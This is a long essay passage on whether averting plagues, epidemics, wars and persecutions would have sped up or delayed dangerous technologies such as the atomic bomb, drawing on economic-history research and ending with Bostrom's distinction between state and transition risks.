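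The toy model assumes that all regions share their ideas, so it divides the region's 30 lost years by five. If the region were completely isolated, its own technology would be 30 years late and everyone else's would be on time. In that case, a disaster in the leading region could delay the first dangerous technology by up to 30 years, depending on how soon another region developed it, while a disaster in a region that was far behind might not delay it at all.

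### How the lead could disappear

In Kremer's model, the six-year difference lasts because population depends on technology, so a world that is behind in technology also has fewer people to help it catch up. The delay would shrink if the population later returned to the size it would have had without the disaster, for reasons unrelated to the missing inventions. The world lost six years of work by 360 million people, or about 2.2 billion person-years, which seven billion people would make up in less than four months. The same disaster could therefore delay modern technology by six years or by less than four months, depending on what determines the size of later populations.

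A bottleneck could also erase the lead. If people could build factories only after a legal reform that came in 1700 with or without the plague, the inventions that came sooner in the plague-free history would have to wait for the reform, and much of the six-year lead might disappear. Jones's results make such a bottleneck plausible, since rewards for inventors depend on law and politics as well as population size. But if growing towns and trade caused the reform, it would also have come sooner without the plague, and the lead would remain.

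Kremer's estimates of medieval population are a century apart, so they can't show whether a delay of a few years lasted. Shulman expects gains in technology to last better than most other influences on the future, because higher output leads to further growth. Someone who tried to change the culture of later generations would have been less likely to succeed, since most religions die out, people destroy books, and others often have the same ideas independently.

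### Whether a few years matter

*Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, a forum post that builds on Shulman's calculation, assumes that a saved life matters more when fewer people are alive. Saving someone in a year when nine-tenths of humanity dies would then do ten times as much good as in a normal year. But disasters that large are very unlikely, so the post concludes that saving lives in normal times does more for the long-term future in expectation. One commenter objected that its formula for the size of disasters makes extinction almost impossible by assumption, although a new technology might cause far larger disasters than one would predict from smaller ones. Another pointed out that saving lives in a catastrophe might also prevent a permanent collapse of civilisation, a benefit unrelated to the pace of invention.

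In another online discussion, a reader raised a more basic objection to the post. The reader thought that saving lives has a negligible effect on the long-term future unless it does something more specific than make everything happen faster. The reader argued that most of today's existential risk comes from human technology, and that reaching that technology sooner shouldn't change the risk. The reader also estimated that reaching a good future a year late would lose only about one ten-billionth of its value.

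The author replied that the existential risk in any one year might be no higher than one in ten billion, in which case a year's delay would matter as much as a year's risk. He based this figure on guesses of a 1 in 100 million chance of human extinction each year and a 1% chance that extinction would be an existential catastrophe, since another intelligent species or a benevolent artificial intelligence might follow. The reader thought the true risk was vastly higher. The author agreed that Shulman had not presented ordinary life-saving as one of the best ways to improve the long-term future, and expected the measurable effects of health programmes to fade to nothing over time.

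By the reader's estimate, the toy disaster's six-year delay reduces the future's value by six ten-billionths, so a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of survival would matter more. The reader allowed that risk might rise if technology developed faster during the most dangerous period, as opposed to that period simply starting earlier. In Kremer's model, a medieval plague would not have changed how fast technology developed during that period, because its effect on the pace of invention ends when the population recovers.

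## Plagues, famines and better health

The imaginary disaster used to illustrate Kremer's model killed 40% of a region's people. The Black Death killed roughly the same share of Europeans, and historians can use records of wages, rents and city populations to check whether those deaths slowed the region's development.

### The death toll and the recovery

Plague reached the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 on ships from the Crimea and crossed Europe within about five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a review of the research, estimates that it killed 30–50% of the population of Europe and the Middle East, but also cites estimates of 40–60%. The review's own average for 274 places in Europe is 40%. Local rates varied widely. About 80% of people died in Trento and 45% in nearby Verona, while Milan escaped fairly lightly.

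The number of deaths is even less certain than the share. Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, estimate 15–25 million deaths among roughly 40 million people. Kremer's population figure for 1300 is almost twice as high, and a 40% death rate would then mean about 32 million deaths.

The plague is unusually useful to economists because it killed people but left land, tools and buildings intact. Jedwab and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a city's death rate and its size, density or access to trade. So if hard-hit cities later developed differently from others, the deaths are a likely cause.

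By 1500, cities had on average regained their earlier populations. Barcelona took only five years and Venice 25. But cities recovered mainly by attracting migrants, which did not replace the dead. In many parts of Europe the total population kept falling until 1450, partly because the plague kept returning. England had about 5 million people in 1300 and 3 million in 1500.

This is slower than the 150-year recovery in the earlier illustration. Suppose a region's population stayed 40% below its old level for a century and then recovered steadily over another 150 years. If invention is proportional to population, the region loses

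0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 ÷ 2 = 70 years

of inventive effort. If it supplies a fifth of the world's inventions, the world falls 14 years behind instead of six.

Much of that loss came from the later outbreaks, so the size of the delay depends on exactly what someone averts. Turning the ships away from Messina might have achieved little. Jedwab and colleagues think the disease could just as well have entered Europe through Genoa, Vienna, Prague, Leipzig or Visby.

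### What happened to incomes

With fewer people on the same land, each survivor should have been able to produce more. In England, though, crops at first went unharvested, building stopped and real wages fell by about 20% in two years. Wages then rose, and according to Voigtländer and Voth they roughly doubled in the "golden age of labour" after 1350.

Workers' yearly earnings probably rose by less than the recorded wages. The wage records come mostly from large building projects and large farms, and they don't show how many days people worked. England had 20 to 27 non-Sunday holidays a year before the plague and around 40 a century later. One historian cited by Jedwab and colleagues doubts that farm labourers could find 250 days of work a year at the recorded wages. Output per head is a better guide to what a society could spend on schools or experiments, and in Britain it rose by about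 a third.

The first premise depends on how much incomes rise. With the 19% rise that Kremer's model implies, a region that loses 40% of its people invents as much as before only if each survivor's inventiveness rises with roughly the cube of income. If income rises by a third, slightly less than the square is enough. If income doubles, inventiveness can rise less than proportionally. So where incomes rose strongly after the real plague, they may have offset more of the lost invention than the model implies.

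Incomes didn't rise strongly everywhere, as Jedwab and colleagues show:

| Region | First decades after the plague | Later |
|---|---|---|
| England | Wages rose greatly, output per head by less | Lasting growth from the seventeenth century |
| Northern Italy | Wages and output per head both rose | Both declined from the sixteenth century until the nineteenth |
| Spain | Output per head fell until about 1400 | Stagnation, especially after 1600 |
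| Egypt | Irrigation works decayed and wages in Cairo fell | Textile makers lost markets to Europeans |

Spain already had plenty of land and few people, so losing more of them disrupted farming and trade without relieving overcrowding. Egyptian farmers depended on irrigation works that needed the same upkeep however many people were left to do it. Some marginal farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder.

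Economic historians call the benefit of having more land per person "Malthusian" and the opposite force "Smithian", after Adam Smith. A large population supports bigger markets, in which people can specialise, and a plague shrinks those markets. Where the Smithian force was stronger, plague left a smaller, poorer population, and the first premise is much better supported.

### Did the plague help Europe to grow?

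Under Malthusian conditions, the survivors' gains should have disappeared as the population recovered. But by one estimate, income per head in western Europe rose by 30% between 1500 and 1700. Voigtländer and Voth try to explain how this was possible.

They propose that over a certain range of incomes, Europeans died faster as they grew richer. Richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food and more on manufactured goods. Workers made those goods mainly in cities, where deaths far outnumbered births. Rulers could also raise more tax to spend on wars. Marching armies and growing trade spread disease. These deaths kept the population from growing enough to bring wages back down.

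Such an economy can settle at a lower level, where wages and death rates are both low, or at a higher level, where both are high. A small rise in wages from the lower level fades, but a rise past a certain threshold moves the economy to the higher level, where it stays. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the Black Death raised wages past this threshold.

Voigtländer and Voth calculate that their model can account for Europe's higher incomes in 1700 "without technological change". Europeans in the model are richer because there are fewer of them, so the model can be right even if the plague hastened no inventions. To conclude that averting the plague would have delayed modern technology as well as kept Europe poor, one must also assume that richer societies industrialise sooner. Voigtländer and Voth cite several growth models in which this happens, including one of their own, but these are theoretical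 results, not measurements of what Europeans invented after 1350.

Their comparison with China also looks less secure than it did. They accept that the plague struck China too, and attribute the lack of a lasting rise in income there to healthier cities and to political unity, which meant fewer wars. But Jedwab and colleagues report that many historians now question whether the plague reached China at all. The comparison may still have some value, because surviving records suggest that China's population collapsed between the late thirteenth and late fourteenth centuries, when the country suffered epidemics and civil war.

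Better evidence for a boost to invention comes from what people did with their higher incomes and new bargaining power. Student numbers at Oxford rose from 1,192 in 1320–39 to 1,547 in 1380–99, although England had far fewer people by then. Europeans produced more books per head, even before printing. In England, about half the population were serfs in 1300, about 35% in 1400 and almost none in 1500, mainly because serfs left for places with better terms. If Jones is right that rewards for inventors mattered more than the number of people, changes like these could outweigh a large loss of population.

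There are reasons to be careful with each of these claims. Universities mostly trained lawyers and clergy. Lords in eastern Europe imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, so scarce labour didn't free workers by itself. Craft guilds also seem to have become more active after the plague, but historians disagree about whether they spread skills or kept out competitors and new methods. Poorer people in England were already marrying late a century before the plague, although some scholars credit the plague with this habit, which kept families small and incomes higher in north-western Europe. Late marriage was also common in parts of central Europe that stagnated.

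Jedwab and colleagues also compared 15 European countries. A plague death rate of 40% was associated with a rise in the share of people living in towns that was 6 to 10 percentage points larger by 1750. Most craftsmen worked in towns, so this supports the idea that the plague was a stimulus. But it is a correlation among only 15 countries, and much else happened to them over those four centuries.

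Europe's lead over Asia and the Middle East is weaker evidence than it seems that the plague sped up technology, because Europe could have gained that lead by being set back less than other regions. If the plague had set Egypt back by 40 years and England by 10, England would have pulled ahead of Egypt, but the steam engine might still have come later than it would have without the plague.

The Black Death neither confirms the first premise nor reverses it. Judging by population alone, averting the plague would have brought technology forward by perhaps 6 to 14 years. Higher incomes, more schooling and freer workers after the plague would reduce that figure, and could in principle mean that averting it would have delayed technology. The research that Jedwab and colleagues review is mostly about wages, cities and institutions, with little on invention, so it can't show which effect was larger.

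### Later epidemics, and famine

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 2.1% of the population in affected countries. Voigtländer and Voth cite a 2003 study by Brainerd and Siegler, who concluded that the economies of the American states with the most deaths grew markedly faster afterwards than those of other states. This could be similar to the wage rise after the Black Death, or it could be a rebound, if the economies of the worst-hit states had shrunk the most during the epidemic.

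Comparing states is a poor way to find lost inventions. If an engineer who died in Pennsylvania would have designed a better pump, factories in Ohio lost the pump too, so the loss would not appear as a difference between the two states. By the method used for the plague, a worldwide loss of 2.1% that took 50 years to recover would delay technology by 0.021 × 50 ÷ 2, or about six months. Studies of regional growth rates could not detect that delay.

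Economists also disagree about the economic effects of HIV in Africa. Young argued in 2005 that the epidemic would let survivors consume more because it made workers scarce. Lorentzen, McMillan and Wacziarg countered in 2008 that people who expect to die early have less reason to save and invest. Voigtländer and Voth, despite their view of the fourteenth century, accept that many studies find that epidemics and wars lower incomes today. They attribute the difference to skills. When a medieval farm labourer died, someone else could work the land, but when a trained nurse dies, most of what made her work valuable is lost. Wages after the Black Death are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a modern disaster, and averting a modern one is more likely to speed up a region's development.

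Averting a disaster also leaves more people to feed. A severe famine had already reduced Europe's population in 1316–21, and some historians believe that overcrowding had left western Europeans poor and malnourished by the time the plague came. If so, without the plague there might have been more famines, which would have killed some of the additional people. A higher-yielding crop eases this problem permanently because the same fields can feed more people, whereas a shipment of grain ends only one famine.

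### Better health since the 1940s

Modern medicine provides a test in the other direction. Acemoglu and Johnson (2009) describe how, from the 1940s, new treatments and international health campaigns cut deaths from infectious disease so quickly that life expectancy in some poor countries rose from around 40 years to over 60. Some experts expected such improvements to bring very large economic gains. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an estimate by Gallup and Sachs that eliminating malaria could add as much as 2.6% a year to growth in income per head in sub-Saharan Africa. Over 40 years, that would make people there 2.8 times as rich as they would otherwise have been.

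Economic growth pays for hospitals and clean water, so faster growth in healthier countries doesn't show that better health causes growth. In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) avoided this problem by using only the part of each country's health improvement that came from medical advances made elsewhere. They started with the country's 1940 death rates from 15 infectious diseases. They held each rate constant until an effective remedy became available worldwide, then set it to zero. The sum of these rates is the country's "predicted mortality" for each year.

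For example, suppose one country had 300 deaths a year per 100,000 people from malaria and 200 from tuberculosis, and another had only the 200 from tuberculosis. When a remedy for malaria arrives, predicted mortality falls from 500 to 200 in the first country and stays at 200 in the second. The size of the fall depends on which diseases a country already had, not on how well its economy did afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson also found that predicted mortality had a large effect on changes in life expectancy from 1940 but none before, as expected if the remedies were responsible.

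Acemoglu and Johnson found that a 1% increase in life expectancy raised population by 1.7–2%. If this holds for larger changes, a rise in life expectancy from 40 years to 60 would make the population 2 to 2.25 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Total output rose much less than population, and in an earlier version of the study (2006) they report that this was still true after 40 years. They found no evidence that better health made people richer on average.

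Bloom, Canning and Fink argued that the calculation should also account for life expectancy in 1940. The least healthy countries had the most to gain from the new medicine. If poor health in 1940 also held back their later growth, leaving it out would make the medical gains look less useful than they were. In a second article called *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) maintained that the gains had no positive effect on income per head over 40 or 60 years across a wide range of specifications. The result was the same when they divided output by the working-age population, so the large number of young children doesn't explain it. Other economists have found positive effects, negative effects and no effect, and the question remains open.

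For the first premise, what happened to population matters more than who is right about income per head. A large gain in health produced many more people, at least over a few decades. But if Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the countries they studied had no more to spend on each child's schooling than before, and total output, which Shulman used to measure the lead, rose less than the growth in population might suggest.

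Part of the reason may be limited land. Jedwab and colleagues cite an estimate by Weil and Wilde that today's poor countries would be 26% richer per head if they had half as many people. By the same formula, doubling the population would leave people about 17% poorer. Better health would have to make each person about a fifth more productive to keep incomes level. Higher-yielding crops could also offset the loss from population growth, so improvements in food and medicine may together bring development forward by more than the sum of their separate effects.

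### Fewer deaths, fewer births

The additional population is also smaller than the number of lives saved, because parents who lose fewer children give birth to fewer. Roodman (2014) reviewed the evidence on the size of this effect in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*.

A child's death can lead to another birth in several ways. Parents who want two surviving children may try again after losing one. Others have more children than they want from the start, in case some die. A baby's death also has a biological effect, because the mother stops breastfeeding, which tends to prevent pregnancy. In a study of 8,000 women in Bangladesh, the death of a newborn multiplied the mother's monthly chance of becoming pregnant by about 60, compared with about 6 for the death of an older child.

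Simple comparisons greatly overstate how much preventing child deaths reduces family size. In developing countries between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, the average number of births per woman fell from 6.1 to 2.7, and the number of her children who died before age 15 fell from 1.8 to 0.21. That is about two fewer births for each death prevented, which, taken at face value, would mean that saving children shrinks the population. But contraception, women's schooling and better-paid work also reduced births. And because women had fewer children, fewer could die, so the fall in births caused some of the fall in deaths.

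Roodman puts more trust in studies that follow what happens after a death. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where families were large but getting smaller, researchers studied about 30,000 births and found 0.37 to 0.52 extra births for each baby who died in its first month. A short, incomplete paper on 43,000 women in northern Ghana, where few couples limited their families, reported no effect. In a group of mostly richer countries over the twentieth century, a fall in deaths led within a generation to an almost equal fall in births.

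He concludes that saving a child's life prevents nearly one birth where couples have about two children and plan their families. Where couples hardly limit births, as in Niger and Mali, he thinks it more plausibly prevents a third to a half of a birth. Saving 1,000 children would then add about 500 to 670 people in Niger and almost nobody in a country with small families.

Two qualifications support the premise. Treatments that keep women of child-bearing age healthy can raise the number of births, because more pregnancies end in a live birth. Parents with fewer children also often spend more on each one's schooling, so better health might produce more inventors without producing more people.

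The offset is consistent with the population growth that Acemoglu and Johnson measured. Birth rates in many countries stayed high for decades after death rates began to fall, and in England the delay was more than 150 years. Roodman also thinks lower mortality caused less than half of the eventual decline in births. The response of births to deaths is therefore a better reason to doubt the first premise for a health programme today than for one in 1950 or for a plague in 1348.

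### Which lives reach the frontier

A region can grow much richer by copying others' inventions without changing when dangerous technology first arrives. Acemoglu and Johnson compare countries, Brainerd and Siegler compare states, and most of the work on the Black Death compares cities or regions. These comparisons leave out whatever all the places share, including new ideas.

By a rough calculation, the post-war health campaigns could have had only a small effect on technological progress. Suppose that the countries with the largest gains produced 2% of the world's new techniques, and that their populations doubled without anyone becoming less inventive. The world's inventive effort would rise by 2%, adding one year's progress over 50 years. The real share might be smaller or larger, and it would grow as people emigrated or their countries did more research.

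Today, the places where saving a child adds most to the population are generally poor and do little research, while in the countries that do most of the research, parents tend to respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children. In medieval Europe, by contrast, couples did little to limit births once they had married, and northern Italy was perhaps the richest economy in the world. If averting mass death can speed up technological progress by increasing the population, it would more likely have done so in 1348 than in Niger today. But averting the Black Death would also have meant forgoing the higher incomes and freer workers that followed it, which could have cancelled the gain.

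## Wars and persecutions

Like the Black Death, a war kills people and disrupts trade, but it also gives governments a reason to build better weapons. It can therefore slow most kinds of progress while speeding up the most dangerous kind. The development of nuclear weapons during the Second World War is the obvious test of whether averting a war would have left more time to handle dangerous technology.

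### From fission to the bomb

The main ideas behind the atomic bomb came before the Second World War. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for six years. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. By the time Germany invaded Poland the following September, Szilárd and Albert Einstein had written to President Roosevelt about a possible bomb.

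The Second World War gave the American atomic bomb programme money, staff and urgency. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project tested the first bomb in July 1945, less than four years later. The project took 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The historian Alex Wellerstein says it created an entire industry, as well as a weapon, in an "unusually compressed timescale".

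Fear of Germany made the Manhattan Project urgent. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, name Szilárd, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe as the émigrés at the core of the project. Many of these scientists believed they were racing Hitler to the bomb. The fear was reasonable at first, since Germany might have managed a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about the middle of 1940. But in June 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale project. It expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the workers and materials for other weapons. By the time American spending peaked, the United States had no German rival in building the bomb.

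One guess is that the bomb would have come about ten years later in peacetime. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that American leaders would have rejected such an expensive and difficult project if they had thought it useless against Germany. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt may have mattered less than its fame suggests, since more than two years passed before Roosevelt approved the programme. The historian Wellerstein, in *If Einstein Had Never Been Born, Would We Still Have Nuclear Weapons?*, also thinks Einstein was less important to the bomb than most people assume.

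A simple calculation shows how a smaller budget could cause a delay of this size. Suppose that half of the project's four years went on steps that money could not shorten, and that a peacetime government would have spent a fifth as much each year. The other two years of work would then have taken ten, for a total of 12. Starting in 1941, the project would have finished in 1953, eight years later than it did. These proportions are invented, and a peacetime government might also have started later.

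Forecasts of how long a country will take to build a new weapon have a poor record. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Soviet spies had passed on much information from the Manhattan Project, so four years isn't a good estimate for a country working alone either.

Other writers disagree with the ten-year guess in both directions. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* includes the claim that the project lost time in 1942 by choosing gaseous diffusion over centrifuges to enrich uranium. On this account, engineers would have solved the problems with centrifuges in another six months, while the membranes for diffusion took two years. If so, the war didn't bring the bomb forward by as much as it could have. But the first bomb the project tested used plutonium,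 so faster uranium enrichment would not necessarily have sped it up.

*We could have been nuke-free* (2019), a sympathetic review of a book by Peter Watson in the campaigning newspaper Green Left, maintains that nobody ever needed to build nuclear weapons. That may be true, but it seems very likely that someone would have built them anyway. Physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939, reactors built for electricity also produce plutonium, and it would have taken only one government to start.

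### A bomb after Stalin

A ten-year delay would have moved the first bomb to about 1955, after Stalin's death in March 1953. Proposals in the late 1940s to put nuclear weapons under international control failed partly because of his distrust and partly because the United States had little interest in them. Some people therefore conjecture that international control would have had a better chance if the bomb had come after his death.

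The bomb might also have arrived less dangerously. In July 1945, some 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilárd that asked the president not to use it unless Japan had first refused to surrender. They warned that if rival powers were free to build such weapons after the war, cities everywhere would be in constant danger of sudden destruction. If there had been no war, no government could have presented the bomb as the weapon that ended it, and other governments might have hurried less to get one.

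The conjecture has several weaknesses. Stalin's death would have removed only one of the two obstacles to control, since an American government that had just built the bomb in 1955 might have been as reluctant to give it up as Truman's was. Stalin's successors also didn't always keep agreements. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, although the United States had already abandoned its own programme.

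Without the Second World War, more than the date of the bomb would also have been different. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* raises the possibility that Hitler never came to power. In that case, many of the physicists who fled would have stayed in Germany, which might have become the first nuclear power. Or several countries might have built bombs at about the same time, with no single leader to propose a system of control. Stalin might have lived longer without the strain of the war, or lost power sooner.

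Hiroshima and Nagasaki may also have taught people to fear the bomb by showing what one small bomb did to a city. Leaders who knew the weapon only from tests might have been quicker to use it, perhaps after building hundreds of far more powerful ones. A later bomb could still have been safer, but a ten-year delay alone doesn't establish this.

### Rivals at peace

Governments have also rushed to build weapons in peacetime. In January 1950, President Truman ordered a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a report to the American government warned of a "missile gap". Intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. The United States hurried to build its own, which may have brought the build-up forward by about five years.

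In 1961, the year before the Cuban Missile Crisis, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about 40 American ones. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, later wrote that the fear of Soviet missiles had rested on an illusion. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged that fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

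Averting a war doesn't delay a weapon if governments remain just as frightened of each other. But the rivalry behind the hydrogen bomb and missiles grew out of the Second World War, which left the United States and the Soviet Union facing each other across a divided Europe. Without that war, there might have been no arms race, or one between other countries.

### What wartime research changed

The atomic bomb was one of thousands of American war research projects. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, through which the American government paid universities and firms for war research. Between 1940 and 1945, the office spent over $9 billion in 2022 prices on more than 2,200 contracts. At the height of the war, government-funded research led to nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

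Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, and compared them by the share of their patents from 1941 to 1948 that the agency had funded. Before 1940, clusters with high and low shares grew at similar rates. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters surged during the war, fell back briefly and then pulled ahead. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than those with no such funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and then returned to their old level. By 1965, there were more than ten times as many as before the war.

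Gross and Sampat think it unlikely that the agency chose fields that were about to grow anyway, because it chose projects for their immediate military use and the clusters had grown in parallel until then. Migration is a harder problem. An inventor who moves from Ohio to Massachusetts raises one cluster's total and lowers another's, so the local results measure the gap between clusters, not the increase in American invention as a whole.

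To look for a national effect, they compared the United States with Britain and France. After the war, patenting in the most heavily funded fields rose over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries. The war's damage to Britain and France may explain part of the difference. But American research did shift towards electronics and communications. Radar accounted for 6.6% of the agency's patents, compared with 0.2% of all American patents between 1933 and 1940. The field in which the agency funded the largest share of invention was nuclear energy.

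The agency gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets, which it regarded as weapons for future wars. It also paid for influenza vaccines, malaria treatments and the mass production of penicillin, which protect people in peacetime too. A war seems most likely to speed up the weapons and medicines that its leaders think they can use before it ends.

Patents don't show how many years ahead of schedule a technology arrived. Gross and Sampat quote a 1946 history by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which claimed that five years of work on radar had advanced the field by 25 years. That would put radar 20 years ahead, but the institute was describing its own laboratory's achievements, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

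Electronic computing is a second technology that the war probably sped up. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* describes ENIAC, built with government money, as the first general-purpose digital computer. The American army wanted it to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Engineers were already building calculating machines in the 1930s, and banks and census offices would have bought faster ones, so peace would only have delayed computers.

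It is less clear that later computers would have been safer. If the theory of computing had advanced on schedule but the machines had come ten years later, the first users might have started with more powerful hardware, without years of practice on weak machines. The atomic bomb had no weak early stage, since the first one could destroy a city.

### Science cut in two

The First World War shows more clearly how a war can slow science. In 1914 the leading scientific nations split, with Britain, France and later the United States on one side and Germany and its allies on the other. Scientists received the other side's journals late, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German colleagues to punish them for supporting it.

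Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the First World War's damage to scientific exchange using publications in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to work from scientists' own countries. Citations of the enemy camp's prewar work did not show the same drop. Scientists therefore probably cited less of the new work because they hadn't read it, rather than because they refused to cite an enemy.

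American biochemists had relied on the best foreign research, while American biologists had relied on research from their own country. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the best work from the opposing camp in the First World War also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The patent result suggests that the split between the camps slowed technology as well as academic publishing.

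The 30% is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean science as a whole slowed by 30%. It leaves out disruption that affected both groups equally, and other scientists may have made some of the missing discoveries a little later. But the most productive scientists lost the most, so the effect on the frontier could have been larger than the number of missing papers implies.

During World War I, both sides recruited prominent chemists to develop poison gas. The German unit under Fritz Haber included Otto Hahn, who co-discovered fission 20 years later. Iaria and colleagues obtained similar results when they left chemists out, so the diversion of chemists into weapons research doesn't explain the fall in output. The war appears to have slowed research that depended on foreign colleagues while speeding up the development of chemical weapons.

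### Did persecution destroy knowledge or move it?

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of these dismissals with those of the Allied bombing that later destroyed laboratories and other buildings. Losing 10% of scientific staff lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of buildings and equipment lowered it by 0.05. Only the dismissals had a lasting effect on output.

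The German universities give reason to doubt the toy plague model's assumption that invention returns to normal once the population recovers. They could appoint new professors, but Moser and colleagues cite earlier research by Waldinger, which found that the departments with dismissals went on to hire weaker scientists. A country that loses its best researchers may lose a much larger share of its invention than of its population.

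But many of those researchers continued to work elsewhere. The Nazis dismissed 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Moser and colleagues found that 26 resumed their careers in the United States, 26 in Britain, and more than 30 in other countries. So roughly nine in ten found professional work abroad. If each was then three-quarters as productive as before, the world would have kept about two-thirds of their work.

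The émigrés also influenced their new colleagues. Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes of American patents in which the émigré chemists were active with 106 in which only other German chemists were active. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' classes. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already promising, so the researchers made a second estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. That estimate was 71%, though it comes from a draft of the study.

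Most of the increase came from Americans who entered these fields rather than from those already working in them. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so they are less likely to have simply switched from one kind of chemistry to another. The estimate falls most when the researchers allow each class to continue its earlier trend, so some of the growth may have begun before the émigrés arrived.

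These results can't show whether the world as a whole gained or lost inventions, because the American study counts patents only in selected fields and doesn't subtract what Germany lost. It also concerns established professors, who had reputations and contacts abroad. Once the war had begun, barely a tenth of the Jews on American waiting lists could meet the financial requirements for entry. Patent records also leave out any inventions lost when the Nazis murdered about six million Jews, including children and students who might have become scientists.

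Where the survivors went may have mattered more for dangerous technology than how much they produced. The physicists who reached the United States found a government that could pay for a bomb, and they had a strong reason to want it built before Hitler had one. Persecution could therefore reduce the world's stock of knowledge and still lead to nuclear weapons sooner. Moser and colleagues couldn't measure the physicists' contribution in the same way, because much of their work was secret and they rarely patented it.

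War still reduces scientists' output and drives some of them abroad. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) report that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, and that about 5% of the most productive scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Some of the lost work has presumably moved abroad with them, but it is too early to know how much will return.

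### Judging a particular war

To tell whether a war shortened humanity's time, one has to compare its effect on the dangerous technology with its effect on everything that came before that technology. Suppose that the First World War and the boycott set physics back two years, and the Second World War brought the bomb forward ten years.

| History | Fission discovered | First bomb | Years between |
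|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1938 | 1945 | 7 |
| Second World War averted | 1938 | 1955 | 17 |
| Both wars averted | 1936 | 1953 | 17 |
| Only the boycott and its delay averted | 1936 | 1943–45 | 7–9 |

If both wars had been averted, science would have been two years ahead, but the bomb would have come eight years later than it did. People would therefore have had ten more years between learning that a bomb was possible and having to live with one. How well they would have used those years depends partly on how much the wars damaged trust between governments.

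The last row is less reassuring because general progress is faster, as in a shift, but the Second World War still begins in 1939. Governments would have known about fission for three years by then, and one might have had a bomb in 1943, while Germany was still fighting. Moving all inventions earlier by the same amount is harmless only if the political events that determine their use also move earlier.

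How the war is averted also matters. If Britain and France had deterred Hitler by rearming sooner, they might have paid for much of the same weapons research without any fighting. If Germany had never elected the Nazis, it would have kept its physicists, but they would have had far less reason to want a bomb. The date of the first bomb could differ by many years between these two ways of averting the Second World War.

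A war can hasten a weapon only if the weapon is already feasible. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed a large share of the people in the German lands, but no seventeenth-century ruler could have funded fission research. The war would have affected the date of the bomb through deaths, disrupted trade and changed institutions, as with the Black Death. Averting such a war could well have made dangerous technology arrive sooner. The argument that peace would have delayed it is much stronger for the Second World War, which began nine months after the discovery of fission.

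## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

Averting the Thirty Years' War might have made dangerous technology arrive sooner, but it is unclear whether that would have made humanity less likely to survive. In a thought experiment in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a lever that controls the pace of large-scale development. Pulling it one way makes technologies and political systems replace one another faster, while daily life goes on at its usual speed. Pulling it the other way lets more generations live and die before one era gives way to the next. Averting a plague may move the lever slightly towards the faster setting.

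Whether faster or slower progress is safer depends on the kind of risk. A state risk accrues for as long as humanity stays at a given level of technology. Asteroids are a state risk for a society that can't deflect them, and the longer it goes without that ability, the greater the chance that one hits. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", comes from developing a new technology. It doesn't necessarily shrink when people move faster, just as running across a minefield at twice the speed doesn't halve the danger. State risks are therefore a reason to speed up if a safer era lies ahead, while transition risks may be a reason to take more time to prepare.

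### Adding up the risk

The hazard rate is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If it is 0.1% for 100 years, humanity's chance of surviving the century is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or 90.5%. If humanity passes through the same levels of technology in 50 years, at the same yearly risk, its chance of survival is 95.1%.

Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If it equals X, the chance of survival is e<sup>−X</sup>. In the slower history, X is 100 × 0.1% = 10%, and in the faster one it is 5%. When X is small, it approximates the probability of a catastrophe, but it can exceed 100%. An X of 2, or 200%, leaves a 13.5% chance of survival.

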